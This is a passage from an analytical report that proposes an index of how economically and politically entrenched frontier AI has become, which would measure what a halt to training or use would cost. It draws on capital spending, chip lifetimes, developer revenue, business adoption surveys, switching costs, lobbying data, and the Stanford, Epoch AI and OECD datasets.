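Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The world total could be 12 million or 16 million H100 equivalents, depending on how long companies take to install the chips they buy. The estimates also cover everything the developers do, including answering users' questions, so the share used to develop new models must be smaller still. If training halted, the rest of the computing power could still be used as it is now.

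It would be wrong, though, to conclude that less than half of the spending has anything to do with the frontier. Companies decide what to build by looking at future demand, and the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster each year than the world as a whole. Their share after *t* years is

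20% × 1.33<sup>*t*</sup>,

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The spending that a halt threatens would then grow faster than spending as a whole. So an index that used total capex would overstate entrenchment today and understate how quickly it was rising.

### What a halt would take away

The cost of an AI halt to a company is the future income it gives up, not the money it has already spent. The same is true of closing a coal plant early. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a cluster with three years of useful life left. It expects to earn $3 billion a year by training and selling new models on it, or $2 billion a year by running existing ones. A halt that allows only existing models would cost the company $1 billion a year, or $3 billion in all. The loss would be the same if the cluster had cost $20 billion.

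The company stands to lose future profit, and its past spending is at best a clue to how much profit it expects. Spending is a fairly good clue when the money is the company's own and the contract is recent, but a poor one for old assets, for spending meant only to keep up with rivals, and for projects whose backers have since lost faith in them. If each company builds mainly because the others do, a halt that binds all of them could save them money. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business brought in, which left it $9.1 billion short and selling shares and notes. A halt would not release Alphabet from its existing contracts, but would probably let it sign fewer new ones.

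Leases and debts are a little different, because the company owes the money in future. It owes that money with or without a halt, but a halt changes the income available to pay it. Suppose a company rents a data centre for $1 billion a year and expects to earn $1.5 billion a year there with new models, but only $0.8 billion with existing ones. If the company can leave when a halt begins, it hands the building back and gives up a profit of $0.5 billion a year. If it has a 30-year lease, it goes from that profit to a loss of $0.2 billion a year, possibly for decades. The building's earnings fall by $0.7 billion a year in both cases. A tenant with the long lease bears all of that loss, but if the tenant can leave, the landlord bears part of it, assuming the next tenant will pay only $0.8 billion.

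A long lease settles in advance who will pay for a halt, without raising the cost to the country. This can matter a great deal politically, because a company facing 30 years of losses has a strong reason to fight a halt, and if it might go bankrupt, so do its landlords and lenders. Long leases also suggest that managers expect demand to last, since few would sign for 30 years if they thought it would soon collapse. But the leases don't show whether managers expect to train new models in the building or only run old ones.

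People would also defend jobs. Construction workers and electricians lose work when building stops, whoever bears the financial loss, and they can press their elected representatives to keep it going. Company accounts are little help in measuring this because many of the people who build data centres work for contractors. An index designer would need regional employment figures, and would have to allow for construction that would continue during a halt because existing models would still need somewhere to run.

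### How long the chips last

Long leases strengthen the signal of entrenchment, but short-lived chips weaken it. When chips last only a few years, a halt affects future purchases more than the value of existing assets.

Estimates of chip life vary widely. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper from Georgetown University, puts it at one to three years, while the companies spread the chips' cost over five or six years. The paper bases its shorter estimate partly on an unnamed Google engineer's statement that heavily used chips last one or two years, or three at most, and partly on the speed of technical progress. Nvidia's 2024 chips ran models four to five times as fast as its 2022 chips, and the paper estimates that each unit of text costs about five times as much to produce on three-year-old H100s as on the newest hardware.

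How long chips last affects profits. For a company with $300 billion of chips, replacing them costs $50 billion a year if they last six years, $100 billion if they last three, and $300 billion if they last one. The paper starts from an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will fall about $800 billion short in yearly revenue by 2030, and calculates that realistic chip lives would raise the shortfall to over $1.5 trillion.

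One to three years looks too pessimistic for 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an entire xAI data centre and part of another. Rents would not usually rise for ageing chips that were close to worthless. The paper also predicted that AI capabilities would level off, but they have not. Demand could weaken again, though, and the oldest chips would probably lose their value first. Pirrone and colleagues use four years, which is a reasonable middle value, but an index should show how its results change between two years and six.

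Chips have short lives, but some parts of a data centre last much longer. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure in service, measured by original cost, and the rest is mostly land and buildings. Replacing chips also creates repeat orders, so the shorter the chips' lives, the more a chip maker stands to lose if orders fall. A halt to training would reduce those orders but not end them, because existing models would still need replacement chips.

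### What the economy has riding on it

Wachter and Wachter compare the five companies' worldwide capex with the size of the American economy:

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% by their estimate. The percentages are approximate because some of the money pays for buildings abroad. The 2027 figure is their own estimate from contracts and other statements in company filings.

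They then ask how productive the companies must expect AI to become if spending on this scale is to pay off. In their model a company keeps adding capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover its cost. The amount of capital the AI sector wants is

*K* = *z* × (αΩ / (*r* + δ))<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>,

where *z* is the sector's productivity, α the share of capital in production, *r* the return investors require, δ the rate at which equipment wears out, and Ω an allowance for the chance of a further jump in productivity. If everything else stays the same, doubling *z* doubles the capital the sector wants. The rise in investment therefore reveals the rise in productivity that companies believe in, without anyone having to know *r*. Investment can grow much faster than productivity for a while, because companies have to build the missing capital within a few years. The spending forecast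 for 2027 implies that AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive.

A jump of that size alone adds about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030. But Wachter and Wachter think companies are also betting on more jumps. They assume an even chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which gives a one-in-four chance of two more. With these further jumps, the top of the range is 58 extra percentage points of growth by 2030 according to their abstract, but about 40 in the most extreme scenario described in their introduction. AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%.

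The gap between the model's low and high scenarios may be its most useful part for an entrenchment index. If existing AI systems can deliver the first jump of 5 points, a halt to training would preserve those 5 points but remove the chance of the rest of the gain. Most of the loss from a halt would then be the expected gain from future systems. This is my reading of the model, and it depends on existing systems being able to deliver the first jump, which investment data can't confirm.

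Wachter and Wachter also assume that the companies are right about how much to invest, with the last dollar each one invests just breaking even, so they would mistake a bubble for a rise in productivity. They warn that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match the spending. Alphabet seems far from bankruptcy, since in June it had $242.5 billion in cash and securities against $98.2 billion of long-term debt, although about a third of the cash and securities was SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell. Oracle is in a weaker position. It does not expect to bring in more cash than it spends until 2028, and it is relying partly on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers.

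Estimates of how much the boom has added to American growth so far are much smaller, and they disagree. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock-market boom brings his estimate to about 0.6%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether an estimate subtracts imported chips. If Furman is right, chip makers abroad would lose a good part of the orders cancelled in a halt, and an index for the United States alone would miss those losses.

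Share prices expose more people than construction does. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, points out that the big data-centre owners now dominate the stock indices, so anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably has a stake in them. The companies also own shares in one another's customers and rivals. Alphabet reported a profit of $112.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but only $40.8 billion came from its operations. Most of the rest came from a rise in the value of its stakes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and in a private company it does not name. A halt could wipe out such gains in a day, long before customers noticed any difference.

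Such stakes are part of circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Alphabet has promised the unnamed company, or another private one, up to $20 billion more if it meets certain targets by 2030. In the 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to their customers. When the customers failed, the loans went bad and the sales turned out to have been partly artificial. Campbell Harvey of Duke University thinks the comparison is limited, because Nvidia's lending is small next to the cash it earns and its finances are much stronger than those of Lucent, an equipment maker that collapsed. Circular deals inflate orders and revenue together, so two indicators that appear to confirm each other may reflect the same loan. This is a reason for an index to count only money from outside the industry.

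Lenders outside the industry have already become more cautious. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, with newer data-centre companies, Oracle and the investor SoftBank finding it hardest to borrow. Yet over roughly the same months, Alphabet's commitments rose by about a fifth, from about $900 billion, counting leases, to $1.08 trillion in its next filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Both signals could be accurate if the richest companies were still expanding while weaker ones ran out of credit, but averaging the two signals would hide both trends.

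Customers who came to depend on AI while it was cheap might stay dependent even if lending collapsed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that understated chip costs let the big companies charge low prices for a few years, while customers build AI into their work and sign long contracts. By the time the true costs emerge, leaving may be too expensive for those customers. The paper presents this as a likely scenario and does not measure it. If it is correct, capital spending could fall sharply while entrenchment kept rising, and only data on customers would show the rise.

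## Revenue, use and integration as lagging signals

An entrenchment index also needs lagging signals, because capital spending doesn't measure how far customers already depend on AI. User counts are the easiest of these signals to find but the weakest evidence of dependence. The best evidence would be a record of what organisations could no longer do without AI, but hardly anyone publishes one.

### Users

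In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. A month later, Alphabet announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). An index can't add the two figures, because many people use both companies' products and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a dataset on AI developers, warns that a count for one period can't be converted into a count for another.

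Counts for a single product can also conflict. Pirrone and colleagues cite 557 million monthly ChatGPT users in mid-2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives more than 700 million weekly users by that August. Monthly users include everyone who used the product in any week of that month, so the monthly count should be larger. The lower figure probably leaves out some ways of reaching ChatGPT.

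Epoch AI also reports over three billion ChatGPT messages a day at that time, or roughly four a day for each weekly user. Messages per user would be a slightly better signal than the number of users, since people who depend on a tool tend to use it often. But someone can also send fifty messages in an evening out of boredom and not miss the service if it closes.

### Revenue

Payment is better evidence than use that customers value a service, because someone who pays $200 a month presumably thinks it is worth at least that. But the revenue figures in the news measure different things, and the largest are projections.

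Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its service during a stated period. Annualised revenue, or run-rate, estimates what it would earn in a year at its current pace. Companies typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). You et al. distinguish both from annual recurring revenue, which projects only the income from subscriptions and other predictable sources.

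For a growing company, the run-rate is well above what it has earned over the past year. If sales grow by 10% every month and reach *R* in December, the run-rate is 12*R*, while the year's revenue is

*R* + *R*/1.1 + *R*/1.1<sup>2</sup> + … + *R*/1.1<sup>11</sup> ≈ 7.5*R*.

The run-rate is then 60% higher. Anthropic grew faster than that in 2025, and its year-end run-rate of about $9 billion was roughly double its revenue for the year. The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the confidential prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

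More recent figures are available for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports what OpenAI told its investors, and KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gives the run-rate. Anthropic's first-half figure comes from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), its third-quarter figure from Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026), and its run-rate from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

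| Company | Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue | July to September 2026 | $10 billion |
| OpenAI | Run-rate | September 2026 | almost $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Revenue | 2025 | almost $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic | Revenue | January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Revenue | July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Anthropic | Run-rate | 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |

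OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Quarterly revenue can show when a run-rate is doubtful. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The higher figure would mean sales of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together. That is slightly less per month than OpenAI earned in the spring, which is hard to believe because its sales were rising. The lower figure would mean sales of about $4.2 billion in September, which is plausible. An index should use quarterly revenue, and use a run-rate only until the quarterly figure is available.

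Some of this revenue comes from other AI firms. You et al. give Anysphere as an example of a company that sells applications built on other developers' models. If such a company collects $100 from its users and pays $60 of it to a model developer, the two companies report a total of $160 in revenue, though customers outside the industry have spent only $100. To avoid this double counting, an index should subtract what AI firms pay one another.

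Public documents aren't detailed enough to remove all double counting of revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of them are application companies, part of that revenue also appears in their own sales. Two customers that the confidential prospectus does not name each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and finds 18 business relationships, only four of which both sides name.

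Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of queries. If they are right, several per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from other developers' training budgets, and a halt to training might remove it.

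Sales through the cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft raise a different accounting problem. They brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Many of the buyers are presumably ordinary businesses, so the money isn't circular. But Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a marketing cost, and OpenAI has complained that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. In 2025 the cut was about 16% of marketplace sales, or $351 million, so leaving it out would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. At the $47 billion run-rate that Anthropic announced in May, 8% would be nearly $4 billion. OpenAI's complaint is plausible, but the difference is small next to the gap between a run-rate and a year's revenue.

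Revenue can also fall while dependence rises. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. If a developer halves its price and customers use its product 50% more, its revenue drops by a quarter, even though customers have built more of their work around the product.

High revenue does not necessarily make a halt to training more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. A halt to training would eliminate the need for much of the development spending, and Anthropic would keep its existing customers at least until rivals caught up. It might be more profitable for a while if it could find another use for the computing capacity it has already promised to pay for.

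### Firms that use AI

Official surveys cover many firms that AI companies never mention. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers, a sixth of whom receive the questionnaire every two weeks. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 17% within a few weeks. The jump came almost entirely from the new wording, which also counted businesses that use AI for marketing or office work but not to produce what they sell.

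Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a yearly survey of about 150,000 firms with at least ten employees. It counts a firm as using AI if the firm uses at least one of several listed technologies, such as software that analyses text, recognises speech or identifies images. By this measure, 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

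Private payment data give much higher rates. The AI Index from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, shows that about 45% of its business customers paid for AI products at the end of 2025. The gaps between all these figures come from how each organisation counts. The figures are about a year old, and use has probably risen since.

| Source | What counts as use | Which firms | Result |
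|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | US employers of any size | about 10%, autumn 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | AI in any business function, past two weeks | US employers of any size | about 17%, end of 2025 |
| Eurostat | At least one listed technology | EU firms with ten or more employees | 20%, 2025 |
| Ramp | A payment for an AI product | Ramp's US customers | about 45%, end of 2025 |

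Much of the difference between adoption estimates comes from how surveys treat firm size. Suppose 10% of 90 firms with five employees each use AI, as do 60% of ten firms with 500 employees each. The adoption rate is 15% if every firm counts equally, 60% if the survey leaves out the small firms, and 56% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees. All three are defensible, but the last is probably the most useful for measuring entrenchment because it is closer to the share of the economy that would be affected if firms stopped using AI. It still counts everyone at a large firm when only one department uses AI.

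Ramp's customers also tend to be younger and more technical than the average American business, and they have already chosen modern software to manage their spending. Payment data undercount AI use by missing employees who use free or personal accounts, and overcount it by including subscriptions that nobody opens. But unlike survey answers, payment records don't depend on whether a respondent knows what colleagues are doing or thinks of a spam filter as AI.

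An index could track the trend within each source, but should never splice different sources into one series. An index that used the Census Bureau's unadjusted figures in late 2025 would have recorded a rise of about 70% in business adoption, almost entirely because the survey's wording had changed.

### Work done with AI

Adoption figures count a firm as a user whether AI does 1% of its work or half. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) come closer to measuring how much work AI does by asking American workers how many hours they spend using generative AI. In August 2025 it was 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% the previous November. More than half of working-age adults had used generative AI, so the share of people who had used it was about ten times the share of working hours spent using it.

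They also ask how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. The time saved averaged 1.6% of all working hours, or just under 40 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is a closer measure of what would be lost if AI use stopped than any adoption rate, because it compares work with AI to the best alternative. It leaves out improvements in quality and the effort and expense of switching back.

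People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, though. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating.

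Counting hours will also work less well as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, become more common. An agent working overnight takes up no one's working hours, so an hours-based survey might show the share of work done with AI falling just as firms handed over whole jobs. A better measure would be the share of finished work, such as claims settled or invoices paid, that had passed through an AI system.

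### What would break without it

Suppose two insurers use the same AI model to assess claims, and each pays $500,000 a year for it. Both would count as AI users in Census Bureau and Eurostat surveys, and as AI customers in payment data. The first insurer still employs its 30 claims assessors, who check the model's decisions and handle difficult cases. If the model became unavailable, they could return to the old process within a week, with some overtime. The second has dismissed its assessors and cancelled the software they used. It would have to recruit and train a new team, perhaps over nine months, while customers waited for their money.

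The two insurers differ in integration, the degree to which an organisation's work would fail or cost more without AI. If both had to stop using AI, the second would lose more because its one-off switching cost is much higher. It probably also gains more from AI each year, since it no longer pays the assessors. A halt to training would do little harm to either, since both would keep the model.

No public dataset could tell these insurers apart directly, so an index would need proxies.

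| Proxy | What it would measure | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Money and time needed to work without AI | Very little |
| Contract length | How long customers have agreed to keep paying | Totals in the filings of listed AI companies |
| Outage effects | What stops or slows when a service fails | When most outages happen, but rarely customers' losses |
| Staffing changes | Whether people who know the old process remain | Job adverts and notices of large lay-offs |

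Switching costs are the most relevant and the hardest to find. Much of the business advice about them concerns a narrower problem, dependence on a single vendor, which is the theme of *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). A survey of firms, like one of chatbot users, would have to ask about losing every AI model at once. It should also ask how long the firm would take to return to working without AI and whether anyone there had ever rehearsed it.

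Contract length is easier to find. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to four months of sales at the average rate for the first half of the year. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic itself had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by its November filing. Judging by contracts alone, Anthropic is far more committed to AI than its customers are.

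Contracts understate dependence, however. Most households can cancel their electricity supply at short notice, but almost none could live normally without it. Longer contracts might simply reflect a lower price, because Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. Spending as a share of costs can understate dependence too. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but according to Fried, Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. A company might spend a smaller share than that on payroll software and still be unable to pay its staff without it.

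Outages come closest to an experiment. In the best-studied one, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for most of April 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while people turned to tools for getting around the block. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a much larger sample in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* and got a different result. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. Even a clean interruption with public data can therefore give an unclear answer.

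Italy's ban also came only months after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised around it. An outage today might reveal more, but most last for hours, and a company with no long-term substitute can still postpone a day's work. An index could combine the outage times on AI developers' status pages with public records of activity, such as code uploads or customer complaints. This method would be much better at detecting sudden dependence than at detecting the slow loss of skill.

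*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some evidence on skill from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of the drop. But its design is a good model for an integration measure, because it tests how well people work without AI after they have got used to it.

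Staffing data are more plentiful but less precise. American employers generally have to give public notice of large lay-offs, and since March 2025 New York State has asked them on the form whether automation was a cause. Employers have an obvious reason to leave that box empty, though some may instead blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors like to hear about efficiency. Job adverts partly avoid both problems. If insurers stop advertising for claims assessors for several years, for whatever reason, the number of people who could take the work back is probably shrinking.

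### Organised political interests

People who profit from a technology usually organise to protect it. Lobbying is also a lagging signal, since an industry generally needs income before it can pay for much influence. It is one of the better-documented signals because organisations that lobby Congress or US federal agencies must report their spending every quarter and list the issues they raised. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 458 to 648, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the reports.

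Lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue, so nobody can separate what Amazon spends on AI policy from what it spends on postal rates or labour law. Spending also depends on how much regulation is under discussion, so an extremely powerful industry may lobby very little if no bills threaten it. The number and type of organisations that lobby may therefore be a better indicator than the amount they spend. If hospitals, banks and power companies began lobbying against limits on AI development, it would suggest that opposition to a halt had spread from the sellers of AI to its customers.

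Campaign money is easier to connect to AI because some groups exist specifically to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because these groups have opposing aims, an index would have to sort the money by purpose instead of adding it together. The totals would still be incomplete, since many nonprofit groups, unlike political action committees, don't have to disclose their donors.

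One objection to all these signals is that wide use can create enemies as well as defenders, as Dickens concedes. This happened on a small scale in 2023, when Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. They organised because AI had become good enough to threaten their work. Polls on slowing AI development could show whether such opposition is common, though not whether anyone will act on it.

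The objection is right about politics but doesn't apply to cost. If an insurer replaces its assessors with AI, a halt to use becomes more expensive for the insurer whether or not the assessors campaign for one. The political effect could strengthen or weaken support for a halt, depending on which halt people want. The screenwriters asked for control over existing tools, which a halt to training would not give them. Someone who fears losing a job to next year's model has a much stronger reason to support a halt to training.

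An index should therefore not assume that more users make a halt politically harder. It could record organised opposition to AI alongside organised support, using the same lobbying and campaign reports, and keep both separate from the estimate of economic cost. Unions and residents' groups spend far less than technology companies, so comparing dollars would understate the opposition's strength. Counting strikes, bills introduced and local votes against data centres would partly correct this.

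## What the Stanford AI Index, Epoch AI and OECD.AI can supply

A quarterly index needs data that arrive regularly and in the same form each time. The figures on spending, revenue and use discussed so far come from dozens of filings, surveys and news reports, so taking them from a publisher that already gathers them would save a lot of work. There are three obvious candidates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth yearly report from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Epoch AI maintains free datasets, including *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) and *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online policy observatory called OECD.AI and published an index under the same name in February 2026.

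Epoch AI is the most useful of the three for measuring entrenchment. The Stanford AI Index is more useful as a guide to other organisations' data than as a source itself, and the OECD.AI Index measures something too different from entrenchment to help much.

| | Stanford HAI | Epoch AI | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant series | Investment, business use, job adverts, value to users | Chips, data centres, developers' revenue and computing costs | National AI policies and capabilities |
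| New figures | Yearly, most recently in April | Whenever companies report; chip estimates are quarterly | Two years so far, 2023 and 2024 |
| Delay | About four months after the year ends | Usually weeks or months, occasionally years | About 14 months after the latest year ended |
| First year | 2013 for investment, 2017 for business use | 2022 for chips and revenue | 2023 |
| Measured or estimated | Both, mostly by outside suppliers | Mostly estimated, with ranges for chips | Scores calculated from 28 indicators |
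| Revisions | Suppliers sometimes change past figures | Public log of changes to the chip data | Only one edition so far |
| Reuse | Copying allowed with credit, adapted versions not | Free with credit | Free with credit |

### Stanford's borrowed data

The economy chapter of Stanford's report covers investment, developers' revenue, capital spending, business use and job adverts, which is a large part of what an entrenchment index needs. But Stanford HAI collects very little of this itself. The investment figures come from Quid, a company that tracks deals, and those on business use from the consultancy McKinsey. Lightcast supplies job adverts, LinkedIn supplies hiring data, and Epoch AI supplies developers' revenue. An index that took revenue from both Stanford and Epoch AI would find that they agreed perfectly and learn nothing from it. (The report's steering committee includes people from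 Anthropic and Google, which a suspicious campaigner might object to, but the dependence on suppliers matters more in practice.)

Quid's investment series goes back to 2013, further than almost any other data on AI. Its total for 2025 is $581.7 billion, 2.3 times the 2024 total. That includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which transfer ownership of companies without necessarily funding anything new. Private funding, at $344.7 billion, is closer to a measure of new money. Neither the total nor the private figure includes the data centres that companies such as Alphabet build for themselves, or most government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so comparing countries by private funding understates China's commitment to AI.

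Copying other people's data also introduces mistakes. The 2026 report puts Google's capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion, while You et al. give $91 billion to $93 billion. The lower figure fits much better with Alphabet's accounts, in which spending roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, so an index that used the higher figure would record growth of about a third instead of more than 100%. In a smaller slip, the chapter's highlights put the share of organisations using generative AI at 70%, while its main text puts it at 79%.

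McKinsey's survey measure of AI adoption has almost no room to rise. In 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI somewhere, up from 78% in 2024. The indicator can gain at most 12 more points, even if firms hand over half their work to AI in the next five years. The 2025 figure is also about five times the Census Bureau's figure for American firms, probably because McKinsey hears from many more large companies.

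Estimates of how many people use AI vary nearly as much. The report's headline figure of 53% comes from a survey of American adults under 65, but Microsoft's usage records put the United States at 28.3%, in 24th place worldwide. Microsoft's series covers many countries by the same method, but it began only in 2025 and comes from a company that sells AI.

The most valuable number in the chapter comes from an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up every generative AI tool for a month. Because the question covers every tool at once, the answers come much closer to entrenchment than a count of users does. The average user wanted $98 in 2025 and $125 in early 2026. With 115 million users, the yearly value is

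$125 × 115 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion.

The median user, though, would give up AI for a month for $11.40. A minority who value it very highly account for most of the $172 billion. A halt to use would therefore give a small number of people a strong reason to fight it and mildly annoy a large number.

There have been only two rounds so far, with 1,400 and 2,000 participants, and both concern a halt to use. Nobody seems to have asked the matching question about a halt to training, which is how much people would want in return for keeping today's models and not getting better ones. The question would be cheap to add, and the answer would be more useful to an entrenchment index than most of the series in the chapter.

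The report's timing limits its usefulness for a quarterly index. The investment figure for 2025 came out in April 2026 and will be about 16 months old when the next edition replaces it. Past figures can also change. Lightcast has revised its earlier counts of job adverts, although Stanford HAI says the year-to-year trends remain consistent. The licence allows anyone to copy the report but not to distribute adapted versions. Taking single numbers is probably fine, since American copyright doesn't cover facts, but an index builder who wants to publish a rearranged copy of the tables should ask first.

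### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford also combines some of these series into a composite index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes the 2024 version, which scores 36 countries on 42 indicators. The indicators fall into eight groups, or "pillars", which cover the economy, infrastructure, research, education, public opinion, government policy, diversity and responsible AI.

The tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. For a country with the value *x*, the score is

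100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest values are those of any country. The country with the most AI investment gets 100 for investment and the one with the least gets 0. A weighted average of the indicators gives each pillar's score, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the country's total. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

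Four senior members of the Stanford team chose the weights. Each separately rated the indicators and pillars on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median rating. Users can set their own weights with sliders. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data left out too many countries. This is sensible in a ranking, where missing data could make a country's position unfair, but it would be a serious mistake in an entrenchment index. Integration is probably the most important thing to measure and certainly the worst documented, so the same rule would push its weight towards zero.

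The tool replaces missing values with the median of the other countries' values. A country that publishes nothing about its AI job market therefore scores as if its job market were typical.

The Stanford team considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI, but dropped it because the available surveys covered too few countries. They also left out opinion polls, since pollsters don't always repeat them every year and tend to change the questions. As a result, the economy pillar consists of investment, newly funded companies, hiring and skills. It measures the AI industry and its workers, but includes almost nothing on the industry's customers. An index for the United States alone could use the Census Bureau's survey, because it wouldn't need similar surveys from other countries.

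As of April 2026, the tool still covered 36 countries, and Stanford HAI planned to update it by the end of the year. Microsoft's country figures could now fill part of the gap in data on AI use, though they cover people, not businesses.

### Epoch AI's companies, chips and buildings

Epoch AI publishes fewer series than Stanford but explains much more fully where each number comes from. By September 2025, *Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) had gathered 30 reports of revenue, 33 of usage and 11 of spending on computing, covering seven developers. It grades each figure as confident, likely or uncertain. It also separates computing for research and training from computing for serving customers, the distinction that a halt to training requires. However, a trend in computing spending would be hard to draw from 11 records.

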